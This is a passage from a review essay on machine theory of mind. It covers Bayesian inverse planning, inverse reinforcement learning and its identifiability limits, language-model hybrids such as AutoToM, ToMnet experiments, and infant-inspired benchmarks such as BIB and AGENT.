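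The two inferences also depend on each other. If the onlooker learns that she knew the seller was away, only the second and fourth rows remain. They have equal posteriors, so the probability that she prefers falafel drops back to 0.5. Inverse planning considers every combination of belief and desire at once, which answers Bennett's objection that an observer cannot infer either without assuming something about the other.

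### Do people reason this way?

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared inverse planning with human judgement. Sixteen people watched a dot, described as an alien, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The film paused partway and they rated how likely each goal was. The paper compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. Three used inverse planning and differed in what they assumed about the dot's goal: a single fixed goal, a goal that could change on the way, or a final goal with a possible stop before it. The fourth used a rule of thumb, that the dot is heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

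The changing-goal model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the rule of thumb's at 0.96, so the two were equally good on most paths. They differed when the dot's latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well but it had earlier gone round a wall that had a gap. A dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. People took this into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts, while the rule of thumb made the two goals about equally likely. The fixed-goal model's correlation was only 0.82. It could account for detours only as mistakes, so it matched people best at a low β of 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model.

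In another experiment, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which route the same dot would take from a new starting point. The model with an intermediate stop did best, at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the changing-goal model. An observer can explain any path by inventing enough stops along it, so the model gave more complicated goals a lower prior. Like the participants, it favoured a hidden stop only when the detour was large or the dot kept passing through the same place. But the best list of possible goals differed between experiments, and the researchers had to supply each list.

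In all these models, the dot could see the whole maze, so it could not have a false belief. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the framework to infer beliefs and desires together. The fullest test is *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). In its main scenario, a hungry student leaves his office and can see a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, and turns back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck there, although that truck never appears.

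In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 73 such scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed was in the far parking spot. In the second, 176 people recruited online saw only a walker's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew which carts the walker preferred, but two of the carts might be closed, so there were 24 possible arrangements. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, on scenarios not used to fit the model.

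| Model | What it assumes | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | The walker acts on what he has seen and believes, and walking has a cost | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| "TrueBelief" | The walker always knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| "NoCost" | Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| "MotionHeuristic" | Ratings follow from the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

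The two models that leave out either false beliefs or the cost of walking could not predict people's judgments of belief at all. The motion rule matched the full model on beliefs, so the belief results alone are no evidence that people reason about minds. But the rule did worst on desires and was well behind the full model on judgments about the hidden carts. It also required fitting ten weights to the ratings in the first experiment and 48 in the second, whereas the full model used the same principles in both.

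The full model's match on desires is less precise than 0.91 suggests. The match came from distinguishing seven broad types of scenario, and within a type the model did not predict small differences between people's ratings. Baker and colleagues also excluded five of their original 78 scenarios because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent. The experiments therefore show how adults interpret sensible behaviour, but not whether the same inferences would be correct about real people, who are often less sensible. The researchers suggest that people may see others as more rational than they are.

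### Costs, rewards and the robot that learns by watching

The walker's utility in these examples is the reward of a meal minus the cost of getting to it. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour in these terms, using what they call the *naive utility calculus*. An observer assumes that others weigh the rewards of their options against the costs and choose whatever leaves them best off. Separating rewards from costs explains why an observer can learn more from some choices than from others. If the woman in the open street had stopped for noodles, the posterior for noodles would have been 0.77 at β = 1, lower than the 0.86 for falafel when she walked on, because she might have stopped only for convenience. An observer who already knows her tastes can also infer her costs. If she loves falafel but stops at the noodle stall, she may find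 walking difficult, perhaps because her feet hurt.

Liu and Spelke (2016) cite evidence from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues that children attribute beliefs and desires in this way by the age of five. In those experiments, five- and six-year-olds inferred a character's abilities from its choices and preferences, and its preferences from its choices and abilities. Another of the group's studies connects this with moral judgement, since judging a refusal to help requires knowing how hard helping would have been. When two characters refused to help, toddlers thought the less competent one was nicer, apparently because helping would have been harder for it.

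Engineers approach the same problem through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. It takes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns a reward to each action in each state) that would explain it. Psychologists mostly want to know what an observer would conclude from one short path, while engineers usually have many demonstrations and want a reward function that a robot can pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot might infer a reward function instead of copying people because it may need to perform better than they do or work in surroundings where nobody has shown it what to do.

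The first methods searched for a reward function under which the person's behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers now prefer "maximum entropy" methods, which date from 2008. These apply the softmax rule to whole paths instead of single steps, so the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its value.

### Too many hypotheses

Inverse planning quickly comes to require a lot of computation because every hypothesis needs its own plan. If the woman might value each of three stalls at any of ten levels, she has 1,000 possible desires. Combined with ten possible beliefs, that makes 10,000 hypotheses. With ten stalls, there would be ten billion possible desires, even before counting beliefs. Planning for someone who cannot see everything is also hard, and no known method does it both exactly and efficiently in general. Baker and colleagues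 used approximate methods, which can handle millions of states. Recursive theory of mind requires still more computation, because each hypothesis about a person must also include her model of somebody else.

To save computing time, a machine can alternate between updating its estimate of the beliefs while holding the desires fixed and doing the reverse. It can also use a neural network trained to make fast approximate inferences. ToMnet, a 2018 system from DeepMind, has no planning model and learns to predict agents' behaviour from examples.

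However fast the computer is, somebody still has to write the list of hypotheses. That is easy for food trucks but impossible for everything a person might believe or want in ordinary life. The list must also include norms if the machine is to infer them. If it contains only tastes, the machine will draw the wrong conclusion about a woman who passes both trucks because she is observing a fast.

Since 2024, several groups have used large language models to supply the missing hypotheses. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for most of the tasks that a researcher used to do by hand. In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh.

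The language model first extracts the events from the story and proposes a few possibilities for what Kavya saw and believed. After discarding the implausible ones, it estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, and the system combines them into a posterior. In this story the first attempt considers only the roses, what she saw of them and what she believes, and leaves the answer at 0.50. The system then decides whether to consider more, by scoring each version of its model:

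*U* = −*H* − α|*M*|

Here *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0.69 for an even split between two answers and 0 for certainty. |*M*| is the number of mental states in the model, and α is a small penalty for each one. The system adds a mental state only if the gain in certainty is greater than the penalty. For Kavya, it adds her goal and takes her action into account, so her use of the roses becomes evidence about what she believes. In longer stories, the system can also add earlier moments if the answer is still uncertain.

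In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about what characters think and want. Using OpenAI's model GPT-4o, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly on average, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. Models the researchers specified by hand did only slightly better, at 82.7%. AutoToM's gain over GPT-4o alone was largest on MMToM-QA, whose questions combine video with long descriptions. Accuracy there rose from 44% to 75.5%. On the short stories of BigToM, it rose by less than five points, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro alone did almost as well as AutoToM.

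More specialised programs sometimes beat AutoToM on the tests they were built for, but they don't transfer well. BIP-ALM, an earlier program that combines inverse planning with a language model, scored 76.7% on MMToM-QA but only 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, a test with several interacting people. Companies have released much stronger models since GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these results don't show that a current model needs the same help.

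Other systems from 2025 divide the work differently. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues' "thought-tracing" has a language model keep several hypotheses about a character and reweight them as the story goes on. Another approach trains small language models to estimate the likelihoods, then uses these small models to guide models of up to 405 billion parameters. It reportedly improved on the best earlier methods by 4.6% on tests that combine video and text.

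All these hybrids are only as reliable as the language model's hypotheses and estimates. According to Zhang and colleagues, AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges the probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or overlooks a mental state that matters. But its model of the other person is explicit, so a user can see which of these errors it made.

### What behaviour cannot settle

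Even with unlimited computing power, a machine would have trouble inferring what a person wants, because her behaviour also depends on how well she pursues it, and the machine sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *planner* for whatever turns her desires into actions, including her biases and bad habits. If *R* is her reward function, *p* her planner and π her policy (what she would do in every situation), then π = *p*(*R*). They suppose that the machine already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing, but it still has to work out which *p* and which *R* produced π.

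Any reward function at all is compatible with her behaviour, because some planner would turn it into exactly those actions. Three of the possible combinations are clearly absurd:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |

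Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help to prefer simpler explanations, as the maze model did when it gave a low prior to extra stops. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour also generate it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the behaviour. A program that already contains her behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three absurd combinations, so each is about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

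A sensible account of a person is probably longer. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for a bottle of wine, and why it changes what she will pay for chocolate even more. Worse, any sensible account has an almost equally simple opposite, in which she wants the reverse and reliably acts against her own wishes. In the open-street example, this means setting β to −1, which makes her more likely to choose the worse option. The same step past the noodle stall then gives a probability of 0.77 that she prefers noodles.

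Some parts of this argument are weaker than others. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only informal reasons for thinking that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, and they call that step a conjecture. The opposite account is harder to dismiss, since any ordinary language can reverse a reward function and a planner in a few symbols. A machine that could not tell the sensible account from its opposite might try to bring about what people don't want.

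The usual reply is to assume something about how people plan. The softmax rule with a positive β is one such assumption, and it excludes the opposite account. But it treats mistakes as random, whereas many human mistakes are systematic. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman considered someone who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. An observer who assumes only random error will tend to conclude that she prefers doughnuts, especially if it happens every week. An observer who allows for a bias towards immediate rewards can conclude that she would rather have eaten at the café and should perhaps take another route. A machine that includes this bias in its model can estimate how strong it is from her choices.

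More data can settle such details, but it cannot justify assuming that her temptation is a bias rather than something she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative because they define what counts as a reasonable choice. A machine that makes a wrong one can become very confident of a false conclusion. People also disagree about what is reasonable. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Speech is also behaviour, so asking people what they want helps only if the machine assumes that they know and will answer truthfully.

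Humans understand one another because they share many such assumptions. Language models may have learned some of them from human writing. When AutoToM's language model estimates how likely Kavya would be to arrange roses she thought were damaged, it takes the place of the planner. This probably works well for ordinary stories, but nobody has written the assumptions down, so they are harder to check than a single β.

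The problem is less serious for a machine that only has to predict what people do. The sensible account and its opposite imply the same behaviour, so a robot that only needs to keep out of the woman's way can use either. But it needs the right one to fetch her lunch or to learn from her behaviour what she thinks is good.

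## Can a network learn to model other minds from behaviour alone?

For inverse planning, a researcher has to write down what the other person might believe or want and how that person plans. A neural network trained on enough behaviour may be able to learn a substitute for both. Such a network makes predictions using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step to make the predictions more accurate. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) presented the founding example, ToMnet. It predicted the behaviour of simple artificial agents well, including agents with false beliefs. But it may have done so without representing beliefs, and in one experiment it learned from more than behaviour.

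### Three networks in one

ToMnet observes agents in 11-by-11 grids that contain walls and four coloured objects. An agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay still. It consumes an object by walking onto it, which ends the episode. Before making a prediction, ToMnet usually receives some past episodes of the same agent in other grids. It receives no information about the agent's identity or rewards.

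The system has three parts, which train together. The *character net* turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up. The total is the agent's character embedding. The *mental-state net* produces a second embedding from the current episode so far. The *prediction net* combines both embeddings with the current state of the grid:

*e*₁ = *f*(past episode 1) + … + *f*(past episode *N*)

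*e*₂ = *g*(current episode so far, *e*₁)

predictions = *h*(current state, *e*₁, *e*₂)

Here *e*₁ is the character embedding, *e*₂ is the mental-state embedding, and *f*, *g* and *h* are the three networks. The predictions are the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the squares where it is likely to spend the rest of the episode.

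Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn about a new agent. In training, ToMnet is shown many agents and must predict each one's behaviour from only a few episodes. Its weights come to encode what the agents have in common. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a new agent changes only the embeddings, which encode what is particular to that agent. The weights therefore act as a prior and the embeddings as a posterior. ToMnet also makes predictions faster than inverse planning does.

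A character embedding represents another agent separately, as an explicit model does, but none of its numbers has a label such as "wants the blue object". The 2026 review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* classifies ToMnet's reasoning as implicit.

### From random agents to trained ones

The first experiment used agents with no goals. Each had fixed probabilities for its five actions, which Rabinowitz and colleagues drew at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of probabilities. Its parameter α controls how even they are. At α = 0.01 an agent almost always repeats one action, and at α = 3 it varies much more. If ToMnet has seen *n* actions, of which *k* were steps to the left, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of the probability that the next step is to the left:

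(α + *k*) / (5α + *n*)

After a single step to the left, the probability that the agent steps left again is 0.96 for α = 0.01 but 0.25 for α = 3. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents of each kind, and its estimates closely followed the exact probabilities. A network trained on one kind made worse predictions about another, as expected if it had learned a prior. They did not find this surprising, since networks can learn to approximate Bayesian inference in general.

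In the second experiment, the agents could see the whole grid and planned the best route to a favourite object. A single past episode was enough for ToMnet to predict which object an agent would choose in a new grid. With no past episodes, it still predicted sensible behaviour, such as moving out of corners. Rabinowitz and colleagues then heavily penalised a fifth of the agents for moving, so these agents tended to go for the nearest object. If an agent had made a long detour to the orange object in the past episode, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere. If the agent had taken a nearby object, the prediction depended more on which object was nearest in the new grid. An observer using the naive utility calculus, which weighs rewards against effort, would draw the same distinction, but ToMnet did so without calculating a reward function.

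In the third experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used neural-network agents trained by reinforcement learning. One species was blind, one saw a five-by-five window of squares but had no memory, and one had both the window and a memory. Each agent had to reach a subgoal, marked by a star, before consuming its favourite object. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents, then predicted the behaviour of 120 others. The table gives its errors on the new agents (lower is better).

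| What ToMnet could use | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Current state and character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Current state and mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

The drop in error for the next action from 1.12 to 0.73 means that ToMnet typically gave the agent's actual next action a probability of about 0.48, up from about 0.33. The character net helped most in predicting which object an agent would consume, while the mental-state net helped more in predicting the next action. When Rabinowitz and colleagues swapped the character embeddings between agents, the error for the next action rose to 1.69, slightly worse than giving all five actions equal probability. The prediction net evidently relied on what ToMnet had learned about each agent.

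ToMnet's embeddings were unreadable until Rabinowitz and colleagues penalised the network for storing more information in them than it needed. It then used two numbers for an agent's species and two for its favourite object. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls by keeping to the right and one that did so by keeping to the left.

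### When the object moves out of sight

The fourth experiment tested false beliefs, using agents with sight and memory. When an agent reached the subgoal, the four other objects had a one in ten chance of instantly swapping places. An agent with a window of five by five squares could see only two squares in each direction, so it often missed the swap and headed for where its favourite object had been.

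Rabinowitz and colleagues used these swaps to build a version of the Sally and Anne story. An agent sees the blue object it prefers, leaves to reach the subgoal, and the objects swap places. When the swap happened within two squares of the agent, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location. When it happened further away, the agent's next action did not change. Although ToMnet was shown every swap, it predicted this same pattern for agents that were not in its training data. In other grids it was less accurate, and tended to overestimate how much distant swaps would affect agents. It also learned to infer from past behaviour how far different agents could see.

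More surprisingly, a ToMnet trained without any swaps made very similar predictions. It could not have memorised how agents respond when an object moves, because no object moved in its training data. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that a grasp of false belief can arise simply from observing competent agents that see only part of their world, and they gave no special credit to the network's design.

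ToMnet still could not state what an agent believed, so in the fifth experiment Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, as a probability for every square and for the object being absent. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It correctly predicted that agents with narrower views would report false beliefs more often. But its training used the reports as the correct answers, so it had not learned to state beliefs from behaviour alone. The reports also did not affect what the agents did.

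Outside a simulation, nobody can supply a list of what people believe. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an observer might learn from its own mental states instead, though these would be a noisy and biased guide.

Even the first four experiments gave ToMnet advantages that a person lacks. It observed the whole grid, so it never had to infer what an agent might know that ToMnet did not. The new agents came from the same species as the ones it had trained on. In the false-belief experiment, ToMnet trained on only 40 agents but processed 32 million samples of behaviour. The researchers had also kept only the best-performing 20 of every 33 agents they trained, so ToMnet learned little about agents that are bad at reaching their goals.

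### Would a shortcut do as well?

In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that networks can pass such tests by using shortcuts, simple rules that happen to give the right answer. Training does not push a network to learn about minds if an easier rule earns the same score. One of their examples is an earlier experiment by Labash, Aru and others (2020), in which an agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent could not see it, much as chimpanzees do. The agent might have worked out what the other saw, but a rule based on the positions of both agents and the food, and on which way the agents faced, would have been enough.

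Aru and colleagues suggest that ToMnet might have used the distances and positions of objects in the same way, though they do not claim that it did. This is hard to rule out because agents in the grid see everything within their window, so whether an agent notices a swap depends only on how far away the swap is. A network could pass the Sally and Anne test by using the rule "changes more than two squares away do not affect the next step", without any notion of belief. Where agents' windows differed, ToMnet would have needed a different distance for each agent. That comes closer to knowing what an agent can see, but it still doesn't require representing what the agent believes.

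Rabinowitz and colleagues checked their result on many other grids, but only in episodes where the agent had already seen its favourite object. An agent that had never seen the object would also be unaffected by a distant swap, but it would search for the object instead of going back for it. Comparing ToMnet's predictions for these two kinds of agent would help show whether it tracks what each agent has seen.

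One reply is that a model of another agent should be judged by how useful it is for prediction and planning, not by how closely it matches the agent's inner workings. Rabinowitz and colleagues take this view, following Dennett, and point out that people understand one another without knowing how each other's brains work. If ToMnet predicts what agents with false beliefs will do, it may not matter that its method is simpler than ours. Aru and colleagues concede part of this, since people also use shortcuts when they are busy.

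The reply works only if the predictions stay accurate when circumstances change. A distance rule would fail if a wall blocked an agent's view or somebody told the agent about the swap. ToMnet's success with swaps after training without them is therefore good evidence, but the test still used the same kind of grid and the same kinds of agent. Cuzzolin sets a higher standard by requiring a theory of mind to also explain why someone acted, which programs that only extrapolate a path cannot do.

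Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many tasks, then examining their networks. Researchers can test whether part of a network encodes what another agent sees, then remove that part and check whether performance suffers. Swapping ToMnet's embeddings was a rough version of this second step. It showed that the prediction net used the embeddings, but not that they contained beliefs. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that newer, large general-purpose models can still reach up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind training tasks by exploiting accidental patterns, and that questions about belief are especially vulnerable to such shortcuts.

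### Labelling the parts

Several later systems divide the task as ToMnet does. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses three networks to predict the behaviour of agents in cooperative teams, and in *Latent Theory of Mind* (2025), each robot arm predicts an embedding of the other arm's internal state. Other systems train the network on labelled mental states. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise a partner's intentions in the cooking game Overcooked, such as picking up an onion, using correct labels that the game provides.

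In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues tried to make the whole model of another mind explicit. They simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places, such as classrooms and food outlets. All the places were open, but many pedestrians wrongly believed a few were closed. The network estimates what a pedestrian likes and which places she thinks are open, then predicts her destination using only these two estimates and her route so far. In training, it learned from the simulated pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs.

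Halfway along the route, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 35% for a Bayesian program that was given the pedestrians' method of choosing routes. For pedestrians new to the network, the Bayesian program was more accurate, at 40% compared with 36%. The explicit estimates seemed to help with combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training. Given the whole route, the network was right 52% of the time in those cases, compared with 44% for a similar network that learned from the same labels but did not have to base its predictions on the estimates.

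An explicit model also lets a user ask how a person would act if her preferences or beliefs were different. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for one other type of place, the predicted probability that she would go to that type rose by 34 percentage points on average. When they changed her beliefs so that she thought a place was closed, it became a less likely destination, though the effects were less straightforward.

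But the network was poor at detecting false beliefs. It scored only 33% at finding the places a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed, where 100% means finding them all with no false alarms. The score had been 40% earlier in training and fell as the network concentrated on predicting destinations. A version that did not estimate beliefs predicted destinations about as well, to within one percentage point. So a network can predict behaviour about as well without tracking beliefs, at least where beliefs seldom make much difference. This weakens the case for using predictive success alone to decide whether a network has a theory of mind.

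### Observers who take part

People usually have to understand others while taking part in events themselves, and they often miss some of what happens. Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) designed *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* around this problem. Three or four agents move around a grid, each starting with some information. On every turn, an agent can move and say one thing it knows, and it earns points by exchanging information new to the listener. All the agents can see the whole grid but hear only their immediate neighbours. When two others talk out of earshot, an agent has to guess what they told each other.

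Sclar and colleagues gave some agents a table of who knows what, with rules for updating it. One version ignored conversations out of earshot. Another assumed that each speaker had said whatever would earn the most points. A third trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each message. Across settings, the best of these versions scored 42% more on average than agents with a general-purpose memory. The learned version did no better than the two with fixed assumptions, and sometimes did much worse. This is one reason to supply some of the structure by hand.

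Knowing what others know was not enough to play well. In the largest setting, agents that were told exactly what everyone knew averaged 33 points, while a simple fixed routine of meeting in the middle and taking turns to share everything averaged 99. The learning agents had trouble with both planning and modelling one another, so we cannot tell from a low score which problem caused it.

Sclar and colleagues also built small scenes to test specific kinds of reasoning, and the agents failed most of these tests. In a test of recursive theory of mind, an agent had to anticipate where a second agent would go to find a third. The agents passed this test about three times out of four, but agents with no memory and no model of anyone's knowledge did about as well, passing 74% of the time.

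## What have machine builders taken from child development, and has it helped?

Machine builders have borrowed theories of how children understand other people, tests designed for infants, and the order in which children's abilities appear. The tests have been the most useful, because they revealed that some networks predict behaviour well for the wrong reasons. Designs based on psychological theories have also raised scores, though only in small artificial worlds. There is little evidence that machines understand beliefs better if they learn in the same order as children.

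### The child as a theorist

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that a child's understanding of minds is a theory, a set of claims about causes. In this theory, seeing something produces a belief, and a belief together with a desire produces an action. A programmer can write such claims down directly, as Baker and colleagues did for inverse planning. Others build "belief-desire-intention" systems, which Cuzzolin notes have their own programming languages.

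Cuzzolin objects that it would be wasteful for a mind to keep a separate theory of each person it knows. A machine can avoid this by applying one general theory to everyone and storing only a few numbers about each person, such as how much they like different things and how reliably they pursue them.

These programs borrow only part of the psychological account. Gopnik and Wellman held that children revise the theory itself, for example when they first grasp that a belief can be false. In inverse planning, the machine uses observations to update its estimate of what someone believes, but it never revises the assumption that people have beliefs. The programmer supplies the finished adult theory. If the program works, we learn that the theory is useful for prediction, but little about how a child or a machine could arrive at it.

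### Using oneself as the model

Simulation theory suggests a cheaper design, in which an agent uses its own policy as its model of others. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that do this in two-player games where neither player knows the other's goal. Each agent has one neural network, *f*, which it uses in two ways:

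my next action = *f*(my position, my goal, my estimate of your goal)

your next action = *f*(your position, my estimate of your goal, my goal)

The agent uses the same network, with the same weights, to choose its own actions and to predict its partner's, and only the inputs are swapped. In one game, the players collect coins of three colours, and each player's goal is a colour. An agent starts by giving each colour a one-third probability of being its partner's goal. When the partner moves, the agent runs its own network from the partner's position and compares the predicted action with the real one. It then adjusts its estimate of the partner's goal so that the network gives the real action a higher probability. It makes ten such adjustments after each move, then treats the most likely colour as certain when choosing its own next action. The weights change only at the end of the game, in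 response to the reward.

The second line makes the questionable assumption that the partner has already worked out the agent's goal, and gives that goal to the partner's network. The agent therefore has no separate estimate of what its partner believes about it, and recursive theory of mind would require one.

Both players in the coin game receive the same reward:

*R* = (coins of my colour)² + (coins of your colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

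Raileanu and colleagues compared their self-modelling agents with an agent that had no model of its partner and with two that learned to predict the partner's next action without estimating a goal. These two predicted about half of the actions correctly but collected as many coins of the harmful third colour as of their partner's colour. The self-modelling agents collected significantly more of their partner's colour and earned more.

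The design also helped in competition. When there were enough ingredients for only one player's recipe, self-modelling agents won about 75–80% of games against the other designs. But they lost by a large margin to an agent that was told its opponent's goal, so their own estimates of opponents' goals were far from perfect. Across the games, they settled on the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

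In a third game, one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through to its goal. Self-modelling agents still did best on average, but their lead was smaller. An agent had to learn to play both roles itself before it could use its own network to interpret a partner in the other role.

Raileanu and colleagues left the study of partners with different rewards, abilities or strategies for future work, but their method would go wrong with such partners. In the earlier example of the two food stalls, each minute of walking reduced the woman's reward by 1. Suppose it actually reduces her reward by 3 because her feet hurt, while the observing agent still assumes its own value of 1. If she stops for noodles, the agent calculates a probability of 0.77 that she prefers them. With the correct value, the probability is only 0.58, because her sore feet would often make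 her stop there even if she preferred falafel.

A partner who knows less than the agent would cause a similar problem. All the players in these games see the whole grid, and the network has no input for what the partner believes. If such an agent had watched Anne move the chocolate, it would predict, as most three-year-olds do, that Sally will go to the box. An agent can reasonably begin by using itself as a model of a stranger, but it then has to learn how the stranger differs. Cuzzolin likewise wants a machine to keep updating its model of others from experience.

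### Infant tests for machines

Infant studies offered a way to test what a machine has learned about other agents. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapted violation of expectation, the looking-time method that Onishi and Baillargeon used with infants. In one of the experiments behind the benchmark, infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer if the hand reached left for the bear, apparently because they expected it to reach for the same toy rather than the same place.

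In BIB, simple shapes move around a grid. A model watches eight short scenes that establish how an agent behaves, then a ninth with either an expected or an unexpected ending. Surprise is the model's largest prediction error during the ninth scene. The model scores a point if its surprise is higher for the unexpected ending, so guessing yields 50%. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier scenes, so a model that relies on appearances will tend to be wrong.

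Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks whose design drew on ToMnet, training them on most of a set of 28,000 background episodes. Two networks predicted the agent's next action and one predicted the next video frame. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) later tested an inverse-planning model on the same scenes.

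| What the model has to predict | Three neural networks | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the object it chose before, even in a new place | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| A newcomer need not share the first agent's preference | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| The agent may choose the other object if walls surround its favourite | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| The agent fetches a key only when a barrier blocks its goal | 67–80% | 98.5% |
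| The agent takes an efficient path, unless it has moved inefficiently before | 83–89% | 96.0% |

The network that scored 26% had learned that the agent prefers a place, which is the mistake the test was designed to detect. The other two usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The networks also relied on shortcuts where they scored better. They were good at finding the shortest path, but two of them kept predicting it for agents that had always wandered. They also tended to predict that an agent would go straight to its goal, and scored only 47–63% on scenes where the agent needed the key first.

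The background episodes showed agents walking to distant objects and, separately, choosing consistently between two nearby ones. The networks could not combine what they had learned about each behavior when the objects were further away.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model has one general theory. For each agent, it also estimates the probability that the agent will choose each object and a parameter, β, for how efficiently the agent moves. Suppose there are two objects and the model starts with an even prior, equivalent to having seen each chosen once. After eight choices of the blue object, the probability that the agent chooses blue again is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8) = 0.9. For a new agent, it is still 0.5. If walls surround the blue object, the model removes it from the options, so the agent's move to the red one is not surprising.

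The model's near-perfect scores depended heavily on information it was given. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues programmed in the facts that agents pursue objects, walls block movement and keys open locks. The model also received the positions of everything directly instead of working them out from the video, although a version that converted 3D scenes into such descriptions did similarly well on a related test. The results show that the built-in assumptions are sufficient for these scenes, but not that a machine can learn them.

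When BIB appeared, nobody knew whether infants would treat such bare shapes as agents. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*) therefore gave the benchmark to 11-month-olds, who expected the shapes' actions to be directed at objects. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the neural networks showed no comparable understanding of the motives behind the actions. Hein and Diepold (*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*) found that a newer kind of network, a video transformer, matched the infants more closely than the earlier networks, though its errors still revealed weaknesses.

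### Jumping over walls that aren't there

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, used a similar format with 3D films of shapes that walk, climb and jump. The films cover four situations:

- An agent pursues the object it prefers, even if the objects have changed places.
- An agent that jumped over a wall stops jumping once the wall has gone.
- An agent jumps behind a screen. When the screen falls, there should be an obstacle that made the jump worthwhile.
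- An agent overcomes a medium obstacle for one object but only an easy obstacle for another. Offered both, it should choose the first.

Shu and colleagues compared an extended version of ToMnet with a program called BIPaCK, which combines inverse planning with a physics simulator. They also asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the films were. The table gives the proportion of pairs in which each rated the surprising film higher.

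| Test | Adults | ToMnet version | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of film included in training | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One kind of film left out of training | – | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| One whole situation left out of training | – | 0.71 | 0.94 |

On familiar kinds of film, the network was almost as accurate as an individual adult. But it had learned a shortcut for some of the preference films. The agent in those films always avoided the harder obstacle, so the network could be accurate without using the agent's preference between the objects. When Shu and colleagues left the films of an agent passing through a solid wall out of training, the network's accuracy on them was 0.05, because it almost always rated passing through the wall as the less surprising outcome.

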